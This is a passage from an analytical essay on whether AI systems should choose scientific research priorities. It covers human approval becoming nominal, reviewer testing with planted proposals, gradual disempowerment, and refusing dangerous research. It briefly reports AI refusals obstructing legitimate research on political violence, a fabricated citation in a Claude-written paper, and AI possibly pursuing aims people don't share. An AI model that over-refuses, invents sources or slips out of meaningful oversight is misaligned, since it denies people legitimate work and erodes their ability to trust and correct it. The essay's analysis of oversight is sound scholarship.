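People haven't chosen research topics very well either. Scientists keep returning to familiar genes, and funders have neglected diseases such as malaria. Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to keep choosing, accept that scientists and funders pick most questions with little input from the people affected. Letting AI choose would therefore take power mainly from scientists, officials and companies, since the public doesn't have much.

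An AI system might represent the public better than a committee can. In a typical priority-setting partnership on children's health, 22 people attend the final workshop. An AI system could interview millions of people in their own languages, explain what research might achieve, and interview them again after they had thought about it. It could also show how the ranking of research priorities would change if the worst-off patients counted for more.

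Some scientists defend letting AI choose research topics. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate among four groups of researchers. The group led by Eric Schulz would let an AI system with a record of choosing fruitful topics work on whatever it found interesting, within ethical and legal guidelines. They reasoned that nobody knows in advance which directions will be fruitful, so scientists should take any help they can get.

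That is a good argument for letting AI choose between two approaches to fibrosis. It is weaker when the choice is between fibrosis research and a telescope, because both could be fruitful and people would still disagree about which they wanted. Khosrowi makes explicit that the answer depends on values. If science aims only at knowledge, and machines find it more efficiently, then perhaps machines should set as much of the agenda as possible. But efficiency isn't enough to settle who chooses if science should aim at knowledge that matters to people.

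### Human direction

Heidari and Mohseni argue against delegation while assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Most of us would use its answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think we should. But somebody would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers meant for people.

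They propose a test with two parts for deciding whether to delegate a research task to AI:

1. Human understanding: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so.
2. Human direction: accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Heidari and Mohseni divide the second job between two groups. Stakeholders (human institutions and the communities that research affects) have authority over research's goals, priorities and uses. Researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation, and answer to other scientists for their decisions. For example, patients and funders might decide that treating fibrosis matters more than detecting it early, while liver specialists would decide which drug to test and whether the results were convincing.

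The boundary isn't sharp, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. How much evidence a drug trial needs depends partly on how bad it would be to approve a useless drug or reject a good one. Patients have a stake in that, so the two groups sometimes have to decide together.

The main argument for having people direct research is that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue. This argument supports stakeholders' authority better than researchers'. It is a reason for patients to have a say in whether fibrosis comes first, but not obviously a reason for a specialist to choose the drug if an AI system would choose a better one and the patients might prefer to let it.

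Heidari and Mohseni have another argument, which gives researchers a stronger claim to choose. A system that has been accurate so far may fail in a new field, or may pursue aims that people don't share, so someone has to check it without relying entirely on the system itself. They say this argument would be weaker if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims, but the argument from self-government would be just as strong.

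### Announcing the winner without a vote

Even if an AI system understood human values perfectly, Heidari and Mohseni would not let it make the final choice about what science should pursue, though they would welcome its help in combining people's preferences and proposing an agenda. They compare the choice to an election. An AI system that could predict the result with certainty still could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They think decisions about research priorities get their authority in the same way.

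The comparison is persuasive partly because, if the prediction is certain, the same candidate wins with or without a vote, and voters lose only the time it takes to vote. But a system that judged better than people would sometimes choose a different agenda from theirs, and letting people choose could then lead to deaths. The comparison covers that case only if people should choose even when they will choose worse.

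Many people believe that voters should choose their government even if a wise dictator would rule better, partly because a government controls the police and the courts, so citizens need a way to remove it. Choosing research questions gives someone much less power over other people. The argument therefore applies fully only to research that could change who has power, such as work on weapons or surveillance.

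Hardly anyone votes on research priorities today. If neither an AI system nor the present committees have a mandate from voters, a funder might reasonably prefer whichever gets better results. Heidari and Mohseni answer that people should make deliberation more inclusive, not replace it. That may be right in the long run, but it doesn't help a funder decide what to do in the meantime. They cite Kitcher for the idea that deliberation settles what is significant. But his well-ordered science is a standard for outcomes, which an AI system could in principle meet without anyone deliberating.

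Democracies also leave many decisions to people nobody elected. A parliament can tell a central bank to keep inflation low and let it set interest rates. Citizens don't choose the rate, but their representatives can change the bank's instructions. An AI system could set a research agenda on similar terms, and there are other possibilities too:

| Arrangement | Who draws up the agenda | What happens if people do nothing |
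|---|---|---|
| People choose | People, perhaps with advice from AI | No research starts |
| People approve | AI | No research starts |
| People can overrule | AI | The AI's agenda goes ahead |
| AI decides | AI | The AI's agenda goes ahead, and nobody can stop it |

The last arrangement resembles announcing a winner without holding a vote. That is a good reason to reject it, but it doesn't show that people have to draw up the agenda themselves.

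Heidari and Mohseni want people to set the standards for judging an AI system's proposals, endorse the ones they adopt for reasons they can state, keep real authority to reject them, and be open about overriding them. A funder could meet these conditions by reviewing a list written by AI, provided its staff understood what they were approving. For routine choices, Heidari and Mohseni allow more delegation, as long as people still set the standards and can reject proposals. They point out that legislatures also save full deliberation for decisions important enough to justify it. In practice, their framework calls for people to approve major priorities and to have something closer to a power to overrule AI on the rest.

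Heidari and Mohseni's own paper shows how much AI can contribute under this standard. According to Heidari's disclosure statement, Claude recommended building the argument on a single principle, and the wording of the two-part test originated in its suggestions. Heidari accepted the recommendation, adopted the wording with minor changes, and answers for the result. The paper passes its own test because the test requires a named person to endorse the choice and be able to explain it, but doesn't require people to be the first to think of every important idea.

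### Urgent research

Much of Heidari and Mohseni's reply to the concern about lost lives is about understanding discoveries rather than choosing what to study. Doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone knows why it works. They did so with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. Scientists would label an AI system's discovery as verified but not yet understood, and try to explain it while patients were already taking the drug. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on explaining a treatment that works can't be spent on finding another.

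They also allow researchers to skip the work of understanding in an emergency and let AI run the investigation and interpret the results alone. They set four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, stakeholders or their legitimate representatives must agree through a democratic process, researchers must disclose what they have done, and explaining the results must take priority afterwards. People would still choose the question. For example, a government facing an epidemic could hand the search for a vaccine to AI, but people would have to decide that finding one was the priority.

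That decision is easy in an epidemic. Better judgement would help most where the right question isn't obvious, but a human panel might hesitate in those cases. In the cirrhosis example, a year's delay would lead to about 140,000 deaths. Heidari and Mohseni don't want people to ignore better proposals, but people with the authority to reject a proposal can reject a good one by mistake or take too long to accept it.

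A funder could reduce that loss by agreeing in advance what counts as an emergency. It could also let AI start the cheap early stages of a project while people decided whether to pay for the rest. Patients would then lose less of the year if the panel approved the project, and only a little computing time would be wasted if it didn't.

### People set the values and AI does the rest

Under a simpler division of labour, people would state their values and goals, and AI would work out which research would serve them. For example, people might ask for a treatment that helps patients with fibrosis live longer, and the AI would choose the hypotheses and experiments. The question of who judges better would then seldom arise, because people and AI would be judging different things.

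Khosrowi objects that people often discover their values during the research. As machine learning developed, problems of bias, fairness and explainability changed what researchers went on to study. They couldn't have listed all these concerns as goals at the start. Likewise, patients who asked for a longer life might learn from the first trial that the most effective drug leaves them too tired to work. Only then would they have to decide how many extra months would be worth the tiredness.

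Khosrowi sees three further problems. Recommendations can contain values that users can't see and so can't compare with their own. Scientists competing for publications and grants have reason to skip the reflection and follow whatever the system suggests, and it is unclear how an institution could stop them. Most existing systems also give users no way to say which values to apply, though he allows that Google's Co-Scientist may be an exception, because a scientist can describe the problem to it in detail.

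One reply is that people can revise their goals in rounds. They set a first goal, the system does some work, and they look at the results before choosing the next goal. Co-Scientist already allows this. The patients in the example could add a limit on tiredness after the first trial, so nobody would need to know all their values at the start.

How well this works depends on how much happens between rounds. A laboratory whose experiments take a month can discuss each result before starting the next experiment. Agents that run an experiment every hour would finish about 700 between monthly meetings, and most of them could build on an early choice that people would have rejected. Khosrowi similarly worries that Co-Scientist's agents revise one another's work so extensively that values may enter in ways a user would struggle to detect, however carefully the user worded the request.

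The system could stop and ask people whenever its instructions didn't settle a trade-off. But it would have to recognise which trade-offs people care about, so it would already be making some of the value judgements that the division of labour was supposed to leave to them.

Khosrowi's objection shows that people can't always settle the values before the research begins, but not that people must be the ones to discover them. A system with better judgement might realise before doctors did that tiredness would matter to their patients. Khosrowi also describes a view on which a discovery becomes significant partly because people played the right role in deciding that it is. On that view, no machine could take over the decision, however good its judgement. He doesn't take a side, and the view is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a cure for fibrosis would matter just as much no matter who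 decided to look for it.

### A temporary role or a permanent one

Some writers expect people to choose what science studies only as long as they are better at it than AI. In *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, a researcher expects people to steer research until AI is better at knowing which scientific questions people want answered. The researcher also expects people to keep the job of making vague questions precise until AI surpasses them at it. Even a simple term such as "activity" has several definitions in neuroscience, and the answer to a question can depend on which one a scientist uses. AI can help make questions precise but is not yet as good at it as people.

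The essay mainly predicts what will happen, so a reader could accept the prediction and still regret the outcome. It also allows that people may keep one role, because understanding what patients and families need most "might always require a human touch".

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, another of the groups in the debate that Binz and colleagues organised, think people should always choose what science studies, however capable AI becomes. They argue that judgements of significance depend on a culture's values, which change. For example, scientists no longer treat homosexuality as a disorder or study genetics from a eugenic perspective, and they face growing restrictions on animal experiments. Botvinick and Gershman are happy for AI that shares our current values to help people deliberate, but they don't want it to govern how those values develop.

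A system that had perfectly learned the values of most psychiatrists in 1950 would have ranked research on curing homosexuality highly. If psychiatrists had followed its advice, they might have taken longer to change their minds. But people were also in charge when scientists pursued eugenics, and a system with better judgement than theirs would presumably have advised against it. So Botvinick and Gershman also need to claim that it matters who changes a society's values, even if a machine would reach the better view sooner. They seem to believe this, since they call people "the moral agents in the room".

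They also argue from accountability. People control their own actions and voluntarily submit to rules about them. Botvinick and Gershman think that holding AI accountable in this sense would mean treating it as a person, which would have consequences far beyond science. They imagine an AI scientist announcing that it would rather study some other problem. This argument is a reason not to give machines a will of their own, but it applies less clearly to a system that has no preferences and only gives excellent advice.

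Heidari and Mohseni leave the long-term question more open. They think better performance alone would never be enough to justify handing the direction of research to AI. But if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to exclude them from the scientific community, and the wider community would have to decide how to share the job of directing research with them.

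*AI and authorship* (Branas and Levine, 2026) proposes the firmest rule, that people should originate the research question and make the final judgement of the evidence in every published paper, even if this makes research less efficient. One reason it gives is that machines recycle what they learned in training, so the questions they produce could make research increasingly repetitive. That reason wouldn't apply if AI judged better than people, because it would avoid redundant questions. Another reason could still apply, which is that science corrects itself because many people work independently. Thousands of laboratories that followed one excellent AI adviser would all share its mistakes.

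Branas and Levine's rule would be hard to apply. It allows AI to generate hypotheses and find gaps in the literature, but not to supply the initial idea or seed the research question. If a scientist asks AI for a gap in the literature on fibrosis and decides to fill it, the AI seems to have both found a gap, which is allowed, and supplied the initial idea, which is not.

### What researchers would lose

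People may also want to choose because choosing is part of what makes research worth doing. *Implications of Automating Science* (Kureha, 2023) discusses a short story by Ted Chiang in which "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than people, produce all original research. Most human scientists have quit, and the rest try to explain the metahumans' work to other people. They can still learn a great deal about the world, but they no longer decide what research is done. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) defines authorship largely by the ability to form original questions and spot neglected ones. A scientist who accepts that definition would think these interpreters had lost much of what made them scientists.

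In May 2026, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, asked Claude to write a paper about AI in games and to come up with the idea itself (Togelius, 2026, *Where we're at*). Claude worked for about an hour. Togelius found the paper boring but thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at a conference in the field. Peter Mawhorter, another games researcher, then pointed out that the paper cited an article that doesn't exist.

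Togelius had supplied little more than a field and a style to imitate. A better system could correct the false citation and choose a more interesting idea, but it would not give Togelius any more to do. NYU Tandon's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports his concern about the future role of human researchers.

The meaning people find in research is a weak reason to slow down medicine. Someone with liver disease shouldn't have to wait longer for a treatment so that a scientist can enjoy choosing the experiment. That meaning is a better reason to accept slower progress in pure mathematics, where answers are rarely urgent and many people value the understanding more than the result.

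Mathematicians have gone furthest in defending their right to choose. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) describe mathematicians' freedom to shape the direction of their research as a key source of the discipline's strength. They fear that technology companies will cause questions to be prioritized because they suit automated methods rather than because experts judge them to be deep. They ask mathematicians who can't find a suitable tool to consider whether preserving the discipline's values is worth a delay in results. They also call for public laboratories independent of industry.

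The sixteen members of the working group developed the text after a conference in Leiden in 2025. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. In a statement quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, OpenAI expressed respect for the signers and wrote that the questions raised by AI in mathematical research "cannot be answered by a technology company alone".

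In the declaration, Alper, Barany and their colleagues say expert mathematicians should judge which questions are significant, much as Polanyi wanted scientists to govern themselves. Heidari and Mohseni would instead give the wider community authority over goals, including those of mathematics. The two groups could agree to keep the decision away from AI and still disagree about whether the public should be able to tell mathematicians what to work on.

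Even if AI judged mathematical significance better than any mathematician, the company that owned the system could still decide which problems it worked on, and might choose the ones that made the best advertising.

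## When does human approval of AI-proposed research become a formality?

A funder that wants people to stay in charge will probably require someone to approve the AI system's proposals, whoever owns the system. This requirement gives people authority only if they might reject a proposal and their rejection would change what happens. Otherwise they have nominal control, meaning they formally approve decisions but no longer affect them. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up power. Reviewers may have too many proposals to read, know too little to judge them, settle on the answer they saw first, or face rivals who approve faster.

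### Thirty-six seconds each

Suppose a research council has ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week, and its AI system submits 40,000 proposals a week. The reviewers have 400 hours in total, or 36 seconds per proposal, which is about enough to read the title and a short summary. If they instead spend an hour on each proposal they open, they can review 400 a week, or 1%.

The reviewers' control then depends on which 1% of the proposals they read. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 proposals are bad. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them, and the other 1,980 would go ahead. But the council would learn that roughly 5% of the system's proposals were bad, give or take two percentage points, and it could rewrite the instructions or switch the system off. The reviewers would have control over the system as a whole, but over very few individual projects. If they instead read the 400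 proposals that the system ranked highest, they could choose carefully, but only among projects the system had already selected.

Close supervision takes far longer than 36 seconds. According to Harvard FAS, the physicist Matthew Schwartz spent more than 50 hours overseeing AI on one paper, exchanging over 51,000 messages with it and reviewing 110 drafts. He finished in two weeks instead of the three to five months he would have needed alone. But at 50 hours a paper, the ten reviewers could supervise only eight such projects with a week's work.

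Reviewers also become less careful as requests pile up. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are permitting because an agent keeps asking them for permission. Even one agent produces a lot to follow, including its plan, its stated reasoning, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other software. Much of this changes or disappears before anyone can read it. Experienced programmers cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

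### Knowing less than the proposer

Adding reviewers wouldn't help much if they couldn't tell which proposals were bad. If a reviewer judges both good and bad proposals correctly 70% of the time, and 90% of an AI system's proposals are good, then out of 1,000 proposals the reviewer would reject 70 of the 100 bad ones and 270 of the 900 good ones. Nearly four in five rejections would be mistakes.

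| Share of AI proposals that are good | Reviewer's accuracy | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 99% | 70% | 2% |

As the system improves, this reviewer has less reason to reject anything. In the 90% case, rejecting is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad project is nearly four times the benefit of a good one. That may be true of research on dangerous viruses but is seldom true of ordinary laboratory work.

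The calculation covers only predictions, such as whether a drug will reverse scarring. It gives patients no reason to defer to the AI about whether a longer life would be worth the tiredness.

The third row of the table shows what happens if the reviewer's skill declines. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who leave more of the work to a machine get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the fall.

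People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a later test of their understanding, compared with 67% for the others, and saved no significant time. Neither study measured skill at choosing research questions, but that skill could be even harder to keep up because a scientist may wait years to find out whether a choice was good.

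### Seeing the answer first

Reading the AI's assessment too early can sway even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

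The OpenAI study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when working on a specific question they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Anchoring on the AI's suggestions is therefore more of a danger when scientists are exploring directions, which is also when they have the most options.

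On average, the scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They didn't necessarily accept the rest blindly, because a scientist can check an answer against a paper outside the chat. Schwartz did his own calculations without giving them to the model, so he had an independent result to compare with its answer. A grant panel could similarly write down its own ranking before opening the system's.

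### Pressure to approve

Careful review also takes time that competitors may not spend. Suppose two laboratories compete for ten equally valuable discoveries. If both review every AI proposal carefully, each makes five. If only one stops reviewing, it makes eight but loses the equivalent of one on bad projects, for a net of seven, while the careful laboratory makes two. If both stop, each makes five and loses the equivalent of one, for a net of four. Both do better when both review than when both stop, but each does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

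A funder that supports both laboratories could solve this by requiring the same review from each. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that without such a rule, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose out to those that hand more control to AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral inside institutions. Once managers treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, they delegate more, people lose the ability to judge, and eventually nobody can contest the results.

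An organisation under this pressure has a reason to keep requiring a human signature after people stop scrutinising the proposals, because the signature reassures outsiders. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this criticism of governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green found that people seem unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software and for everyone involved to avoid blame. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green added that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases.

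Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to provide evidence that its overseers can do their job and to win public approval. A research council could meet the first requirement fairly easily by testing its reviewers on old proposals whose results it already knows.

### The power of whoever writes the menu

Even unhurried, expert reviewers may have little influence if they can only accept or reject. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official doesn't control.

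The same logic applies to a panel of patients approving an AI system's plan for liver research. Suppose the budget is $10 million, and the only question is how much of it should pay for screening drugs by computer. The panel wants to spend nothing on screening and everything on studies of patients' daily care. The system proposes its own ideal, which is to spend $8 million on screening. If the panel rejects the plan, the current programme continues and spends all $10 million on screening. The panel therefore sensibly accepts the plan, although this moves spending only a fifth of the way to what it wants.

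If the current programme spent 3, the panel would reject anything higher, so the system could get at most 3. With these preferences, the outcome under a veto is the smaller of the system's ideal and the status quo. If the panel could propose and adopt its own plan, the outcome would always be 0.

| Current spending on screening ($ million) | Outcome if the panel can only veto | Outcome if the panel can adopt its own plan |
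|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

So a veto protects people from changes for the worse, but gives them no way to get what they want. It is least useful to people who are unhappy with the status quo, such as patients whose disease few scientists study.

Romer and Rosenthal also showed that a bad fallback gives the proposer more power. Suppose voters want to spend $10 million on schools and dislike overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If a no vote leaves the schools with $6 million, voters will accept up to $14 million, but if it leaves the schools with nothing, voters will accept up to $20 million. In Oregon, the amount a school district could spend without a vote depended on its finances in 1916, and Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low limit would spend more.

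If a funder rejects an AI's proposal, the laboratory may sit idle. A funder that pays for robots whether or not they run therefore has a reason to approve a mediocre experiment. It could reject such proposals more easily if it kept a reserve list of projects that people have proposed and that are ready to start.

Unlike a superintendent who wants a large budget, an AI system may not want anything. But if it habitually proposes drug searches, the panel gets the same options as it would if the system wanted them, and the people who write its instructions do have wishes. A more important difference is that the model allows only one offer, while a panel can reject an AI's plan and get another within minutes, or ask for one without drug screening. Patients who could never have written a research plan themselves could therefore use AI to make counterproposals easily. They would still have to know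 what to ask for, and the system would have to follow their instructions. Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder of Ai2, the institute behind AutoDiscovery, argues that current agents are still difficult to steer.

### What scientists want to keep

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted to hand over time-consuming work, such as processing data, writing code and documenting procedures. They wanted to be able to check how an agent had reached its answer, which sources it had left out and which files it had opened. They also wanted a person to remain responsible for the result.

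Scientists in an Ai2 study wanted different limits on AI use. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. These positions are compatible, since automating routine descriptions doesn't let AI choose what to study. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing from producing it.

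A political scientist warned that limits on what AI systems will discuss could obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses. A panel can't approve a proposal that AI systems won't produce, and it may never find out that the proposal is missing.

Seventeen people from an existing network of researchers can't represent scientists in general, and Ai2 called the study exploratory. The scientists also described what they want to control, which may differ from what they do when they are tired and have many requests to review.

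### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think nominal control could spread through a whole society. In their view, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage even if elections continue as before and no AI system tries to seize power. Politicians might still sign laws while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

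*Gradual Disempowerment* focuses on the economy, culture and the state, but suggests a similar argument would apply to research. A minister could choose national priorities from a list that AI drew up, fund proposals that AI wrote and judge the results from reports that AI prepared. Each approval would be legal, and no scientist would have had the chance to refuse the work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have. If students expect AI to choose research questions, few will spend years learning to do so, and fewer people will be able to object to AI's choices.

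Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the story either need AI systems that don't do what people want, or end with a few people holding power rather than nobody. Heads of state and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and they are few enough to coordinate. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and that society could respond to problems as they appeared.

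These points are stronger against the claim that everyone will lose power than against a worry about research agendas. If a few ministers and executives kept real control while patients and scientists merely signed forms, most of the people affected by the research agenda would still have lost control over it. Responding later also depends on somebody noticing the problem and still having the skill to do better. Davidson replies that AI could help with that too, which may be right if people have independent reasons to trust the AI.

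In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes each loss of control worse but leave out resistance that might stop it, such as protest, political conflict or a change in public attitudes. The Leiden declaration, which mathematicians organised in 2026, supports Jedlička's point that people don't remain passive, although it doesn't give its signers control over what a company's model works on.

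### How ministers and boards manage

People have long directed work that they didn't fully understand. President Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal and left NASA to choose the route. A health minister can't check a hospital's surgery, and a company's directors can't read all its code. Instead, they set goals and budgets, hear from rival advisers, hire auditors and dismiss managers who fail. If this counts as real authority, approval of an AI's proposals isn't a formality just because the people approving them don't understand them in detail.

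Directors who understand too little sometimes fail, however. The board of Theranos, an American company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. The company's technology didn't work as claimed, and the board didn't expose this. Two young employees who had seen the laboratory took their concerns to regulators, and a journalist investigated.

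A minister who relies on human organisations benefits from people like those employees. Heidari and Mohseni make a related point in answering the objection that scientists have always depended on others' expertise. When a scientist trusts a colleague, somebody in the community still understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. If nobody understands an AI's output, there is nobody to question. They attribute a different view to Ortmann, that relying on AI requires only that it has proved reliable.

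An AI's reliability may be enough to justify accepting its choice between two drug molecules, because laboratory tests soon reveal mistakes. Reliability is harder to establish for a ten-year research agenda, because the results arrive late and nobody sees what the rejected agenda would have produced. A council that relies on AI for such an agenda could adopt some of a minister's safeguards by commissioning a second plan from a competing system, paying a few specialists to examine it, and keeping the power to cut the budget.

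### Signs of real authority

The simplest way for a funder to check whether its approvals are a formality is to measure how often reviewers reject or change a proposal. OpenAI says that people still choose its research priorities, and figures on how many of its agents' ideas they reject would make that claim easier to assess. But a low rejection rate is ambiguous, because a panel that has approved 2,000 proposals in a row may have stopped reading them or may have received only good ones.

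A reviewer's own reasons help to distinguish real approval from a formality. An AI system can write a plausible justification for any decision, so a signed justification proves little. A more informative test is to ask reviewers, without AI at hand, what would have made them reject a project they approved. Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing scientists' understanding in a similar way, in settings such as grant panels and job talks, because whether a scientist used AI matters less than whether they can answer for the work without it.

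Another sign is the share of projects that began with people, though nobody can see whether a scientist thought of a question or accepted an AI's first suggestion. A panel could avoid this problem by sealing its own list of priorities before seeing the system's. If almost none of the panel's ideas survive and the panel can't explain why the replacements are better, the system is probably setting the agenda. The funder could also show half the reviewers the AI's ranking and the other half the same ranking in reverse order. If both groups prefer whatever is at the top, the order of the list is determining their choices.

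Planted proposals provide the clearest test. The funder slips some deliberately bad ones into the pile, counts how many the reviewers catch, and withdraws the rest before any work starts. Here are three imaginary panels:

| Panel | Ordinary proposals rejected | Planted bad proposals rejected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | Approves almost everything |
| B | 2% | 80% | Receives mostly good proposals and reads them |
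| C | 40% | 40% | Rejects many, but can't tell which are bad |

Panels A and B have the same rejection rate, and only the planted proposals reveal the difference between them. Panel C does no better than chance, though it looks the most independent of the three. Airport security has used tests like this for years. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. Counting the bags that screeners stopped each day would not have revealed that failure.

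Some of the planted proposals should be technically sound but pointless. If a panel catches every statistical error but approves a well-designed survey of the pebbles on a beach, it is checking methods and leaving the choice of what to study to the AI.

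## Can a society refuse a line of research that AI could carry out?

Most rejected research proposals are just less useful than others, and it does no harm if another laboratory takes them up. But when people reject research because it is dangerous, they usually want nobody to do it. A panel that turns down such a project achieves little if another funder, another country or someone with a capable AI system goes ahead with it.

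### Research that hurts people who are already worse off

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher argued that scientists sometimes have a duty not to investigate a question. He was thinking of research into whether women or members of racial minorities are naturally less suited to some desirable role. His argument applies when five conditions hold:

1. Evidence that seemed to show natural inferiority would revive an old prejudice, while evidence against it would do little to remove the prejudice that remains.
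2. A revival would make the group's lives worse, for example because governments would cut programmes that help its members. The opposite result would bring them no real improvement.
3. People tend to think the evidence for inferiority is stronger than it is.
4. The research will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful reader would give the hypothesis about a 50% chance of being true.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this inconclusive evidence as near proof.

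The group then has a lot to lose from the research and almost nothing to gain. Kitcher thought protecting people who are already badly off was a stronger duty than pursuing a truth that scientists probably wouldn't find.

Galileo's opponents could also have said that his work would do more harm than good. Kitcher answered that people were biased against Galileo's conclusion because it contradicted what nearly everyone believed. A scientist who reports natural inequality today may contradict other academics and official opinion, but agrees with what many people privately suspect.

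Kitcher saw a moral reason to refuse such research but no good way to act on it. He opposed a ban because he expected people to conclude that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and he thought that withdrawing public money might have the same effect. He didn't trust scientists to refuse on their own either, because those drawn to the research would be the least likely to accept his premises.

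Ceci (2009) defended research on such topics by recalling Trofim Lysenko, whose campaign against genetics under Stalin meant the Soviet Union lost a generation of research. That is a strong argument against letting a state decide which theories are true, which Kitcher also opposed. *Two Millian Arguments* replies to Kitcher more directly, using Longino's view that open criticism lets a community overcome its biases. Such criticism could work eventually, but a government may have cut its programmes before the critics finish. Aikin and Talisse also find Kitcher's proposal inadequate, and suggest norms for communicating controversial findings.

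AI could weaken the fourth condition by making some of this research conclusive. It could also let anyone produce hundreds of inconclusive studies, which would make the bias more harmful.

### Dangerous truths and dangerous ignorance

Kitcher's main worry was that people would draw false conclusions from weak evidence. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) considered true information that causes harm or helps someone to cause it. The danger can come from detailed data, such as a weapon's blueprint, or from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to public information can sometimes be dangerous too, because someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which would work best. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can therefore backfire by suggesting that it is valuable.

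Bostrom catalogued dangers without arguing for censorship. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. A society can also just spend less on a line of research. He warned that limits on information have often served special interests, and that exceptions could weaken the habit of seeking and telling the truth. But he pointed out that scholars probably overrate their own fields, which is a reason to involve outsiders in deciding what to promote.

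Refusing research can also leave people less able to protect themselves. When the United States announced a ban in 2026 on federal funding for some pathogen research, infectious disease experts warned that it could weaken preparations for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

How much a country loses by refusing depends partly on what everyone else does. Suppose some research would cause expected harm H no matter who did it, and would bring the country benefits B if the country did it. If the country refuses, there is a chance *q* that somebody else will do it anyway. The country would then suffer an extra loss D because it hadn't learned to protect itself. Refusing is better when

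(1 − *q*) × H > B + *q* × D

If H is 100, B is 10 and D is 20, the country should refuse only if *q* is below 0.75. AI could raise *q* by letting more people do the research. That would weaken the case for refusing alone but also give the country more reason to stop others.

### How earlier refusals worked

| Research | Who decided | Means of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Voluntary restraint, then conditions on grants | Scientists waited, agreed on precautions and resumed |
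| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Scientific academies and many governments | Professional norms and national laws | A Chinese scientist went ahead in 2018 |
| Risky pathogen research, 2014–17 and since 2025 | The US government | Withholding federal money | Stopped some funded work, but couldn't stop all private work |
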